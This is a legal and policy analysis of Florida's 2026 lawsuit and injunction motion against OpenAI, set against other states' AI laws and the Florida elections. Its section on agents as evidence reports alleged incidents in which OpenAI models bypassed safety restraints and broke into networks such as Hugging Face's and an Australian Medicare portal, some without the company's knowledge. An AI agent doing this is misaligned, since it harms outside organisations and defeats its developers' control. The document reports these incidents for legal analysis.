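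Juries have accepted design arguments against social media companies. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction after her lawyers focused on addictive features and avoided the question of who wrote the content, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. This approach is harder against a chatbot because, while a lawyer can separate a social network's endless scrolling from its posts, a chatbot's main function is to produce the words.

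If OpenAI won this point, the state would lose its two strict-liability counts but could continue with most of the others, because negligence and FDUTPA apply to services as well as products.

### Did the user's own act break the chain of causation?

Under Florida law, someone whose wrongdoing preceded another person's crime, such as a murder, is generally not liable for the resulting harm unless the crime was foreseeable. For example, a landlord who ignores repeated break-ins may have to compensate the next tenant whom a burglar attacks, because the attack was the danger that better locks would have reduced.

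OpenAI says it could not have foreseen this shooting. Joshi answers that Ikner's messages, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to realise that he was planning to hurt people. Both statements can be true if nobody at OpenAI read the messages, so Joshi argues that the company should have designed ChatGPT to alert a person who could call the police. CyberScoop reported that she also describes the product's unsafe condition as a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. That would allow a jury to hold OpenAI partly responsible even if the shooting might have happened without ChatGPT.

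The courts' answer will depend heavily on how they define the foreseeable risk. OpenAI had published a warning in 2023 that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, so it foresaw that some users would ask for such help, but it had no comparable warning about Ikner specifically. Joshi has some support from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty of care wherever a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk to others, without requiring the defendant to foresee the exact injury.

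Florida precedent on the duty to warn is more helpful to OpenAI. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the man whom his patient later killed. The judges thought violence was too hard to predict, and OpenAI can make that argument more strongly because it has hundreds of millions of users. Tim Marple, who used to work on spotting threats at OpenAI, told Michigan Public that laws should require companies to report them. Such a law would make Joshi's case much simpler, but Florida has none, so she needs a judge to find the duty in general negligence law. The British Columbia families may have an easier task, because OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the attacker's account months before the shooting there.

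Suicide cases raise a similar issue. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If a jury accepts those facts, they are good evidence that ChatGPT was not the only cause of his death, but they don't rule it out as one of several causes. Careless replies are also most dangerous for vulnerable teenagers.

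No ruling on these arguments in the FSU cases had been reported by early December 2026. Even if OpenAI won completely on causation, Florida would still have a substantial case, because the state can seek an injunction and civil penalties under FDUTPA without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Its deception count, for example, could be based on parents who paid for a subscription after reading that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

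## The request that a court halt new OpenAI models, from September 2026

Florida asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 28 September 2026, soon after a federal judge returned the state's lawsuit to that court. Attorney General Uthmeier wanted the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards while the case was undecided. The state had not requested this in June.

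*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) called the request an emergency one. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) first used the same term but was later corrected. The difference matters because a Florida judge can issue an injunction without hearing the other side only if the harm would occur before that side could respond. Because the request was not an emergency one, OpenAI could expect notice and a hearing.

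### The orders Florida wanted

Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that the state wanted the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
- stop the company from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
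- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language; and
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

News reports differ on the condition attached to new models. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* called it "third-party guardrails". *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) called it "additional safety measures", which OpenAI might be able to supply itself.

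The state had already sought the orders on children's data and misleading claims in June, but it now wanted them before trial. They are the easiest to justify, because federal law already restricts the collection of young children's data and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A judge would probably want the order on misleading claims to identify particular ones, such as the claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe "by default", because OpenAI and the state disagree about what counts as a misrepresentation.

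The orders on how ChatGPT talks would be harder to write. A literal ban on first-person language would stop it from replying "I can't help with that". Questions at the end of answers may keep a lonely teenager talking for another hour, but a tutor also uses them to check that a pupil has understood. OpenAI could also object to the ban on first-person language on free-speech grounds. Requiring a notice that ChatGPT is not a person would be easier to defend and would address much of the same concern.

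### OpenAI's agents as evidence

In June, the state's case was mainly about what ChatGPT told its users and how OpenAI advertised it. The September motion added incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using websites or running code. Walker and Lotz reported that the state's lawyers described several cases in which, by OpenAI's own account, its models had bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks.

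One was a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an experimental OpenAI model allegedly gained unauthorised access to several computer networks in July 2026, ending in a days-long breach involving Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, and in August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI.

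The state's lawyers also cited an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the programming language Ruby, and attempted hacks of US government websites. In another incident, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some of the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Sutton.

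These incidents widened the case. The people described in the June complaint had mostly used ChatGPT or been harmed by someone who had. OpenAI's agents had now attacked the systems of organisations, which did not have to be customers to be affected, and the model in the Hugging Face breach was experimental. Florida was now arguing that a company unable to control its existing models should not build more powerful ones. No Florida statute sets a safety standard for developing AI models, so the state had to base its argument on general law.

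OpenAI would find it hard to deny incidents that it had disclosed itself, but the most striking number in the motion is weaker evidence. The state's lawyers cited an Axios report, published two days before they filed, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. The total covers both companies and includes behaviour as different as a model prompting itself and the hijacking of a website. Walker and Lotz noted that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. The number suggests that the few dozen publicly known incidents were not isolated, but it does not show how many serious ones involved OpenAI.

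### What the state has to prove

The Florida Supreme Court set out the usual test for a temporary injunction in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrow* (2021). The party requesting one must show that:

- it has a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
- other legal remedies, such as damages, would be inadequate;
- it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order; and
- the order would serve the public interest.

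The test is easier to meet for a government enforcing the law. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeals court held that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general power to protect the public), courts presume irreparable harm and disregard alternative remedies. Uthmeier has a good argument that this covers his claims under FDUTPA, because the act expressly lets his department seek injunctions. The presumption less clearly covers the negligence and defective-product claims, which do not enforce a statute.

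Even with the presumption, the state must show that it will probably win on a claim that justifies the particular order it wants. The motion is part of the case filed on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The Hugging Face breach happened in July, so OpenAI could object that the complaint gives no basis for an order about hacking by agents. The state could ask to amend the complaint, or argue that the incidents are new evidence for its existing claim that OpenAI released models without adequate safety testing.

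Florida's procedural rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without referring to another document. A private party must normally post a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction was wrongly granted, but a judge can excuse the state from this. OpenAI could therefore lose months of work with no bond to recover the cost from.

### The request to bar minors

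The state's case is stronger for children under 13 than for older teenagers. COPPA protects only the younger group, and the state would still have to show that OpenAI actually knew it was collecting their data. For a 16-year-old, the state would have to rely mainly on its claims of unfair and deceptive practices.

Deception alone would not easily justify a ban, because a judge could order OpenAI to correct any advertising that misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, and parents could then decide for themselves. The unfairness claim supports a ban more strongly because it concerns the danger of the product itself. A judge who thought ChatGPT was seriously harming teenagers, and that families could not reasonably avoid the harm, could restrict access to it.

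A complete ban would be stricter than anything the legislature has passed for children's accounts. The 2024 social media law lets 14- and 15-year-olds have accounts with a parent's consent, and the failed AI Bill of Rights would have let parents decide whether their children could use companion chatbots. OpenAI could reasonably ask why a judge should use a consumer law from 1973 to impose a stricter rule than legislators were willing to consider.

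The First Amendment is a further obstacle. Judge Mark Walker denied Uthmeier's request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat on First Amendment grounds in August 2025, Bloomberg Government reported. Two months earlier, he had blocked parts of the 2024 law in a case brought by technology trade groups. Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* reported that he applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly demanding test for laws that restrict speech without targeting its content. He called the account limits "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" even if the state had a valid interest in regulating the platforms.

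A federal appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while it considered an appeal, which makes Walker's reasoning a less reliable guide. But a ban on ChatGPT for all minors would be stricter than the law he blocked, because parents could not consent to an exception. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of such bans. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm.

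Florida has a stronger argument about irreparable harm, because money cannot reverse a suicide. The state could explain why waiting for a trial might be dangerous without relying on the legal presumption, but it needs better evidence about the current version of ChatGPT. According to Walker and Lotz, the state's lawyers quoted a researcher's initial reaction to testing how ChatGPT treats minors: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The remark was about the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test, which predates OpenAI's parental controls, so it is weak evidence of the future harm that a temporary injunction is meant to prevent.

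The public interest is mixed, because teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork as well as for conversations that might endanger them, and OpenAI could enforce a complete ban only by checking adults' ages too. A judge might prefer to require parental consent, or to make OpenAI close a child's account when a parent asks. In 2025, Walker let Florida enforce a similar rule that requires platforms to delete the accounts of children under 16 at a parent's request.

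### The request to halt new models

Florida would struggle to show that the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers developing a model. The act covers trade or commerce, which OpenAI engages in when it launches a product, but training an experimental model on its own computers comes before that. The state could argue that the act lets it stop anyone "likely to violate" the law, and that OpenAI trains models in order to sell them. That argument would better support an order against releasing an unsafe model in Florida than one against developing it.

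Public nuisance, the last count in the June complaint, fits the agent incidents better because it does not depend on a sale. An AI system that breaks into other people's computers could threaten the public even if no consumer used it. But the state would have to show a likely danger to the public in Florida, and the incidents it cited mostly happened elsewhere. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and the health portal belongs to Australia. Programmers everywhere use RubyGems, presumably including some in Florida, but the news reports of the motion do not identify any Floridian the attacks harmed.

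Uthmeier could reasonably argue that an agent able to enter an Australian government website could also enter a Florida hospital's network, and that the state should not have to wait for that to happen. Such a disaster would clearly be irreparable. But courts generally want evidence that harm is likely, and even with its legal presumption, the state must still show a probable violation of Florida law.

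#### Can a Florida judge control research in California?

A circuit court in a rural county can give orders to a company based in San Francisco if it has jurisdiction over that company. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General relied on the state's long-arm statute, which covers outsiders who do business or cause certain injuries in Florida, and alleged that ChatGPT had users in Highlands County. OpenAI offers ChatGPT throughout Florida, so it would probably have trouble showing that the court lacks jurisdiction. If the court has jurisdiction, the judge could enforce an injunction by fining the company for contempt.

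The harder problem is that the order could restrict conduct outside Florida. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. The case concerned damages for a repainted car, but OpenAI could argue that the same principle protects research that California permits.

Florida could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected farmers across the country. But that law regulated pork sold in California, wherever farmers raised the pigs. An equivalent AI rule would bar OpenAI from offering a new model in Florida until an independent party had tested it. OpenAI might then have all its models tested to avoid losing the Florida market, but it could still train them. FDUTPA also supports this limit, since its injunctions apply only within Florida.

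#### What would count as an independent safeguard?

The state's request leaves several questions for a judge to settle. OpenAI could hire an outside company to test a model before release, give an outsider control over the systems that contain its agents, or accept a court-appointed monitor, and these options would provide very different levels of protection. Someone would also have to choose the outsider and decide how much risk is acceptable.

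The term "new model" is also unclear. It might cover only large models that OpenAI trains from scratch, or it might include minor updates to existing ones. An order covering every update could stop OpenAI from fixing the faults that worried the state. OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o shows that replacing a model can be a safety measure.

A California case suggests that vagueness alone could defeat the request. Music publishers had asked a federal court to stop Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train its models. According to *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the judge refused mainly because the publishers had not defined the order clearly enough to administer, not because it was technically difficult. They had also failed to prove irreparable harm. The decision does not bind a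 Florida court, and Uthmeier benefits from a presumption that the publishers lacked, but he would face much the same problem of defining the order.

Florida could make its request more precise by asking, for instance, that the court bar OpenAI from giving agents access to the open internet during training until a named evaluator had tested the company's containment and filed a report with the court. OpenAI would know what to do, and the judge would not have to decide whether AI in general was safe. But the judge would still have to design a rule for an industry without the hearings and technical staff available to a legislature or regulator.

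The public interest could also favour OpenAI, because an injunction would not bind its competitors, who could continue building equally capable models with no new safeguards. But a judge who believed that OpenAI could not control its agents might see some value in stopping even one developer, especially for a short period.

### Did OpenAI ask for restraint?

Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had already endorsed what he wanted. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote in the motion, as quoted by Stan. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier said in a video that if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down", he could join the state's request.

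Public statements like these are useful evidence because Florida can generally use a company's own words against it in court. A chief executive who warns of the dangers of moving too fast will find it harder to deny that those dangers exist. But support for a slower pace does not prove that OpenAI broke a Florida law, and it is not consent to an injunction. If OpenAI had wanted the order, its lawyers could have agreed to one in writing, and the judge would probably not have needed to decide most of the disputed questions.

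The warnings could also both help and hurt the state's deception claim. A company that warned governments about losing control of AI while telling parents that its product was safe might look dishonest. But OpenAI could cite the same warnings as evidence that it had not hidden the risks. Much would depend on whether the warnings and the assurances to parents concerned the same systems, since ChatGPT could be fairly safe for a teenager's homework while an experimental agent was dangerous to other companies' networks.

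OpenAI had already paused some of its work when Florida filed its motion. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Walker and Lotz reported that OpenAI would resume only with additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", changes that make a model more likely to behave as its developers intend. The pause ended on 1 October, three days after the state's filing.

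*Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reported Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. The pause partly supports that claim, because OpenAI evidently thought its existing safeguards were not good enough to continue. It also counts against the claim, because the company found a problem and stopped without a court order.

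OpenAI made several changes before or after it resumed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. If these measures work, the incidents described in the motion are less likely to recur, which weakens the case for an urgent order. But OpenAI itself decided when the measures were sufficient, and Florida's main demand was that someone else make that decision.

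The length of the pause also suggests that OpenAI could survive a short halt, so a judge might give less weight to claims of immediate ruin. But the state wanted a halt that would last until independent safeguards existed. If nobody could agree on what those safeguards were, the halt might continue until the end of the trial.

OpenAI made its clearest call for limits two months after the motion, so Uthmeier could not have relied on it in September. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

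Like Florida's request, the proposal would make progress conditional on safety, and Florida could cite it as evidence that such a condition is practical. But the proposal would apply to several companies by agreement and restrict each one only when its models reached a limit, whereas Florida wanted a court to restrict one company immediately. A company can sincerely support a limit that also binds its competitors and still object to an order that restricts it alone.

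### OpenAI's reply and the position in December

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Axios that people wanted to know AI was being developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". In that statement, he did not dispute the agent incidents or discuss the legal test.

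No hearing or ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026. The motion does not restrict OpenAI unless a judge grants it, and the company resumed its most advanced training in October. The judge can grant some of the requested orders and refuse others, and either side can appeal the decision without waiting for the trial.

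## How Florida compared with other states in late 2026

While Florida waited for a hearing on its motion against OpenAI, other states were passing laws with similar requirements. In September 2026 California created a system for independent AI audits, and on 28 October New York restricted how chatbots may talk to children. Democrats run both states. Texas is a better comparison for judging whether Florida was unusual among Republican-led states, because Republicans hold its governorship, legislature and attorney general's office. Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in 2024 but struggled to bring it into effect.

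On the first three measures in this table, which concern written law, Florida had done the least.

| Measure | Florida | California | New York | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of the most capable models | None | In force since January 2026 | Start on 1 January 2027 | None in its 2024 AI act | None in its 2025 AI act |
| Chatbot rules for minors | None passed | Reminders and crisis referrals in force; risk assessments and audits signed September 2026 | Crisis referrals in force; bans on certain features signed October 2026 | No special rules in the 2024 act | No special rules in the 2025 act |
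| Automated decisions | Opt-out from profiling by a few very large companies | Notices and opt-outs due from January 2027 | New York City audits of hiring tools since 2023 | Broad duties passed in 2024; start delayed to June 2026 | Ban on intentional discrimination since January 2026 |
| Dedicated enforcement staff | Office of Parental Rights, for children's cases | Privacy agency with its own enforcement division | AI office at the financial regulator; AI unit under the attorney general | Attorney general enforces the 2024 act | Attorney general's privacy team, since 2024 |
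| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Sued in June 2026 | Not in the October 2026 group | Not in the October 2026 group | Not in the October 2026 group | Not in the October 2026 group |

### Statutes on models, chatbots and decisions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. The act requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also gives developers of these models 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state.

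California has also begun to define who counts as an independent check on an AI company, a question Florida left to a judge. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts on 9 September. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the acts cover. Newsom later ordered officials to speed up the system. OpenAI supported both acts. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

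California requires chatbot developers to publish a yearly assessment of the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the September package also limits chatbot sessions.

New York regulated the design of chatbots in more detail. Its new law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not have unless the company has established that the user is an adult. These include suggesting that it is human, offering personal opinions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. The law also forbids using health or personal information from an earlier session, so if a 16-year-old mentioned her asthma on Monday, the chatbot could not bring it up on Wednesday.

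The definition in New York's law covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from tools limited to purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT is therefore much more likely to be covered than it would have been under Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which applied its strictest rules only to companion chatbots. New York's law also makes no exception for parental consent. A company cannot rely on a user's word that they are an adult, but it must offer a way to prove age that either doesn't require government identification or doesn't reveal who the user is. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

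The text of New York's law gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report on the attorney general's plans, gives June 2027. The governor and legislature may have agreed to a delay at signing, as New York often amends laws that way.

Colorado set the most ambitious standard for automated decisions. Its 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators then moved the start date from February to June 2026, and in April xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court. Two years after the governor signed it, no company had yet had to comply.

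Texas has a general AI statute, though a light one, and Florida does not. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars companies from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime. A hiring tool that rejected more women by accident would not violate it. In a case like the Florida State University shooting, Texas would have to prove intent, the same difficulty Uthmeier faces in his criminal investigation.

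Counts of legislation support the same conclusion, though less reliably. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, sorted state AI bills from 2025 into five themes and listed the states that passed the most in each. California appears in all five lists and Texas in four. Florida appears in none, even though it passed two acts on sexual deepfakes that year and the deepfake list includes states that passed only one. The paper calls its data preliminary, and it evidently missed some of Florida's laws.

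### New York's frontier law and its enforcers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is an example of regulation by statute and agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains who must comply with New York's act. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. Businesses that only use or build on someone else's model are exempt. The act names no companies, but OpenAI almost certainly meets both tests.

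Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year;
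- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of risks from models they use internally; and
- register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

According to DWT, the penalty for failing to report, or for reporting inaccurately, is $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York's regulator is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which until now mainly supervised banks and insurers. The office has broader power to write detailed rules as needed than California's law gives that state's agency. It opened its registration website on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

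A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a second body, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help enforce the state's chatbot and intimate-image laws, propose new policies and provide technical expertise for other investigations. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit.

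According to the law firm Davis Polk, the financial regulator's office handles registration and incident reports and can enforce some duties itself, while the attorney general enforces others. James was still hiring for the unit in November, so its existence is not yet evidence of strong enforcement. Florida had no comparable AI unit.

The RAISE Act, however, targets catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which is how OpenAI describes the answers ChatGPT gave before the Florida State University shooting. The act would almost certainly not have applied to that shooting, which killed two people.

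It might not have covered the July breach at Hugging Face either. Most types of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the breach qualifies depends on facts about the model's behaviour that perhaps only OpenAI knows.

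### Who was suing

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, but other states had also sued by the time PYMNTS called Florida aggressive. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. Like Florida, they relied on consumer-protection law and accused OpenAI of harming children and misleading adults about safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states also wanted to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. Florida had asked for its own limits on new models two weeks before these suits.

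All of the eight states that sued OpenAI except Arizona had Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida's approach was therefore less unusual among Republican states than its fight with the White House suggests.

California, New York, Colorado and Texas stayed out of the October group, but Texas had already acted against an AI company. In 2024 it reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, over allegations that the company had exaggerated the tool's accuracy. New York can regulate AI companies by lawsuit as well as by statute, and it has strengthened its attorney general's powers against unfair, deceptive and abusive business practices in general. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8811* dates the governor's signature on a bill about those powers to 27 March 2026,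 the day she signed the RAISE amendments.

### What a lawsuit can do that a statute cannot

Uthmeier sued OpenAI less than eight weeks after opening his civil inquiry, but the case then spent the summer in a dispute over which court should hear it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Unless the Highlands County judge acts quickly, the act will still impose duties on OpenAI before Florida's lawsuit does.

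The delay also means that the evidence may be out of date. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that everything alleged in the October lawsuits might date from before then. The states replied that the current version was not clearly safer, and the campaign group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. A court can punish OpenAI for what an older product did, but it needs current evidence to decide what the company should change now. California's yearly assessments should produce that evidence, if the auditors are good.

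Lawsuits have the advantage of reaching harms that no legislator foresaw. FDUTPA, Florida's consumer-protection law, has no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths, so Uthmeier can use it even if only one parent was misled. He can also seek money for past violations, whereas the duties in New York's RAISE Act have not yet begun. Litigation can also bring internal documents into open court. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, Bot Mutiny reported, and the public will have to rely largely on an annual summary that starts in 2028 and omits companies' names.

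The disadvantage of regulating by lawsuit is that it binds only the company that loses or settles. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised stronger safety measures and quickly urged its competitors, which had no duty to adopt them, to do the same. OpenAI also complains of being singled out. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, will apply to every developer above its thresholds that offers models in the state. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto safety rules for the whole country.

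Statutes usually give companies clearer instructions. A lawyer can tell a developer today whether it has to register in New York, but not whether a Florida jury would consider its chatbot "unfair". The difference is smaller for New York's chatbot law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, said several of the law's categories were broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, telling a 15-year-old that her essay is good might count as flattery. Companies may not know until the attorney general issues regulations or a court rules.

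The two methods also put different people in charge of the standard. In New York, legislators chose it and the financial regulator can refine it for everyone. In Florida, an elected attorney general picks the defendant and proposes the standard, and a judge accepts or rejects it. If the case settles, the standard will be whatever the two sides negotiate in private. Legislators bargain too. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required a yearly independent audit, but the amended act instead requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators. New York gave up something close to what Florida is now asking a judge to order, but its legislators voted on that compromise and can reverse it for every company at once.

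### Two fair descriptions of Florida

When Senate Bill 482 was still in committee, Florida State University's law school judged that Florida was not "an aggressive first mover" and that California, Colorado and New York had taken "more aggressive regulatory steps". By 30 October, PYMNTS was calling Florida aggressive.

When FSU Law made its assessment, Florida had a few targeted statutes and a chatbot bill that might still pass. Uthmeier's criminal investigation, lawsuit and request to halt new models all came later. The lawsuit made Florida the first state to sue OpenAI, and few regulators anywhere had asked for as much.

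FSU Law looked at legislation, while PYMNTS gave weight to litigation and proposals. FSU Law's judgement on legislation held up well. Florida passed its data-centre law in 2026 but no rules for chatbots or frontier models, while California and New York added several over the same months. The gap between Florida's statutes and theirs was wider in November than in January. PYMNTS fairly described how Florida's attorney general behaved, but the word "regulator" overstates what companies in the state had to do.

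Young AI companies still face few written duties in Florida, but they now have to consider an attorney general who is willing to apply a general consumer law to their products. As a result, one of FSU Law's expectations has held up less well than its others. It thought Florida might attract such companies looking for "regulatory predictability", because the state had avoided sweeping disclosure and licensing rules.

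## The November 2026 elections, Florida's new legislature and the changing federal position

Attorney General Uthmeier won a four-year term on 3 November 2026, so the official who sued OpenAI may well still be running the case if it reaches trial. A new attorney general could have settled the lawsuit or dropped it. *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory* (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026) reports that he defeated José Javier Rodríguez, a Democrat who had been a state legislator and a US assistant secretary of labor. DeSantis had appointed Uthmeier in 2025 to fill a vacancy, and this was his first election to the office. Republicans also won the race for governor, so the result may not reflect voters' views of his AI cases.

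Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, narrowly beat David Jolly, a former Republican congressman who had become a Democrat, in the race for governor. Donalds led by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race, in a state that Trump had carried by 13 points in 2024. *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026) described affordability as the main issue and counted AI data centres as part of it, alongside property insurance and taxes. Donalds succeeds DeSantis in January 2027.

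### What Donalds has said about AI

Donalds had Trump's endorsement but disagreed with him about who should regulate AI. In Miami on 1 June, he said that states "do need to lead when it comes to setting a regulatory framework", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). He said this was because getting good policy through Congress was very difficult. He also sympathised with Trump's reason for wanting a national framework, which he took to be a fear that California would set the rules for everyone.

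When asked about the AI Bill of Rights, Donalds said he would "look at that policy again next year" if he won, but he did not promise to sign it. The only measure he described in June was a right for people to protect their name, image and likeness from use in AI-generated content, which was one of the parts of the package that would have changed existing law least.

Donalds had also given the other side reasons for hope by endorsing a light-touch federal standard for AI in private conversations and questionnaires, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). But he also said, publicly and privately, that states needed to protect children from AI. The two positions are compatible if the federal government sets the rules for building models and Florida sets the rules for children who use them. It is hard to tell from his statements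 whether Donalds would accept that division, and a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with Trump could emphasise the first position and neglect the second.

### Two rival AI groups backed the same candidate

Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns for lighter regulation, had announced in February that it would spend $5 million on Donalds. Public First, a network that supports stricter oversight and has received money from the AI company Anthropic, opposes it in most of the country. The two networks had spent a combined $23 million on opposite sides of a New York City congressional primary earlier in the year. In Florida, both supported Donalds, and by mid-August each had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him.

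Advertisements from Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI. Public First Action's advertisements praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI super PACs nationwide changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, and Leading the Future's omission of AI fits that pattern.

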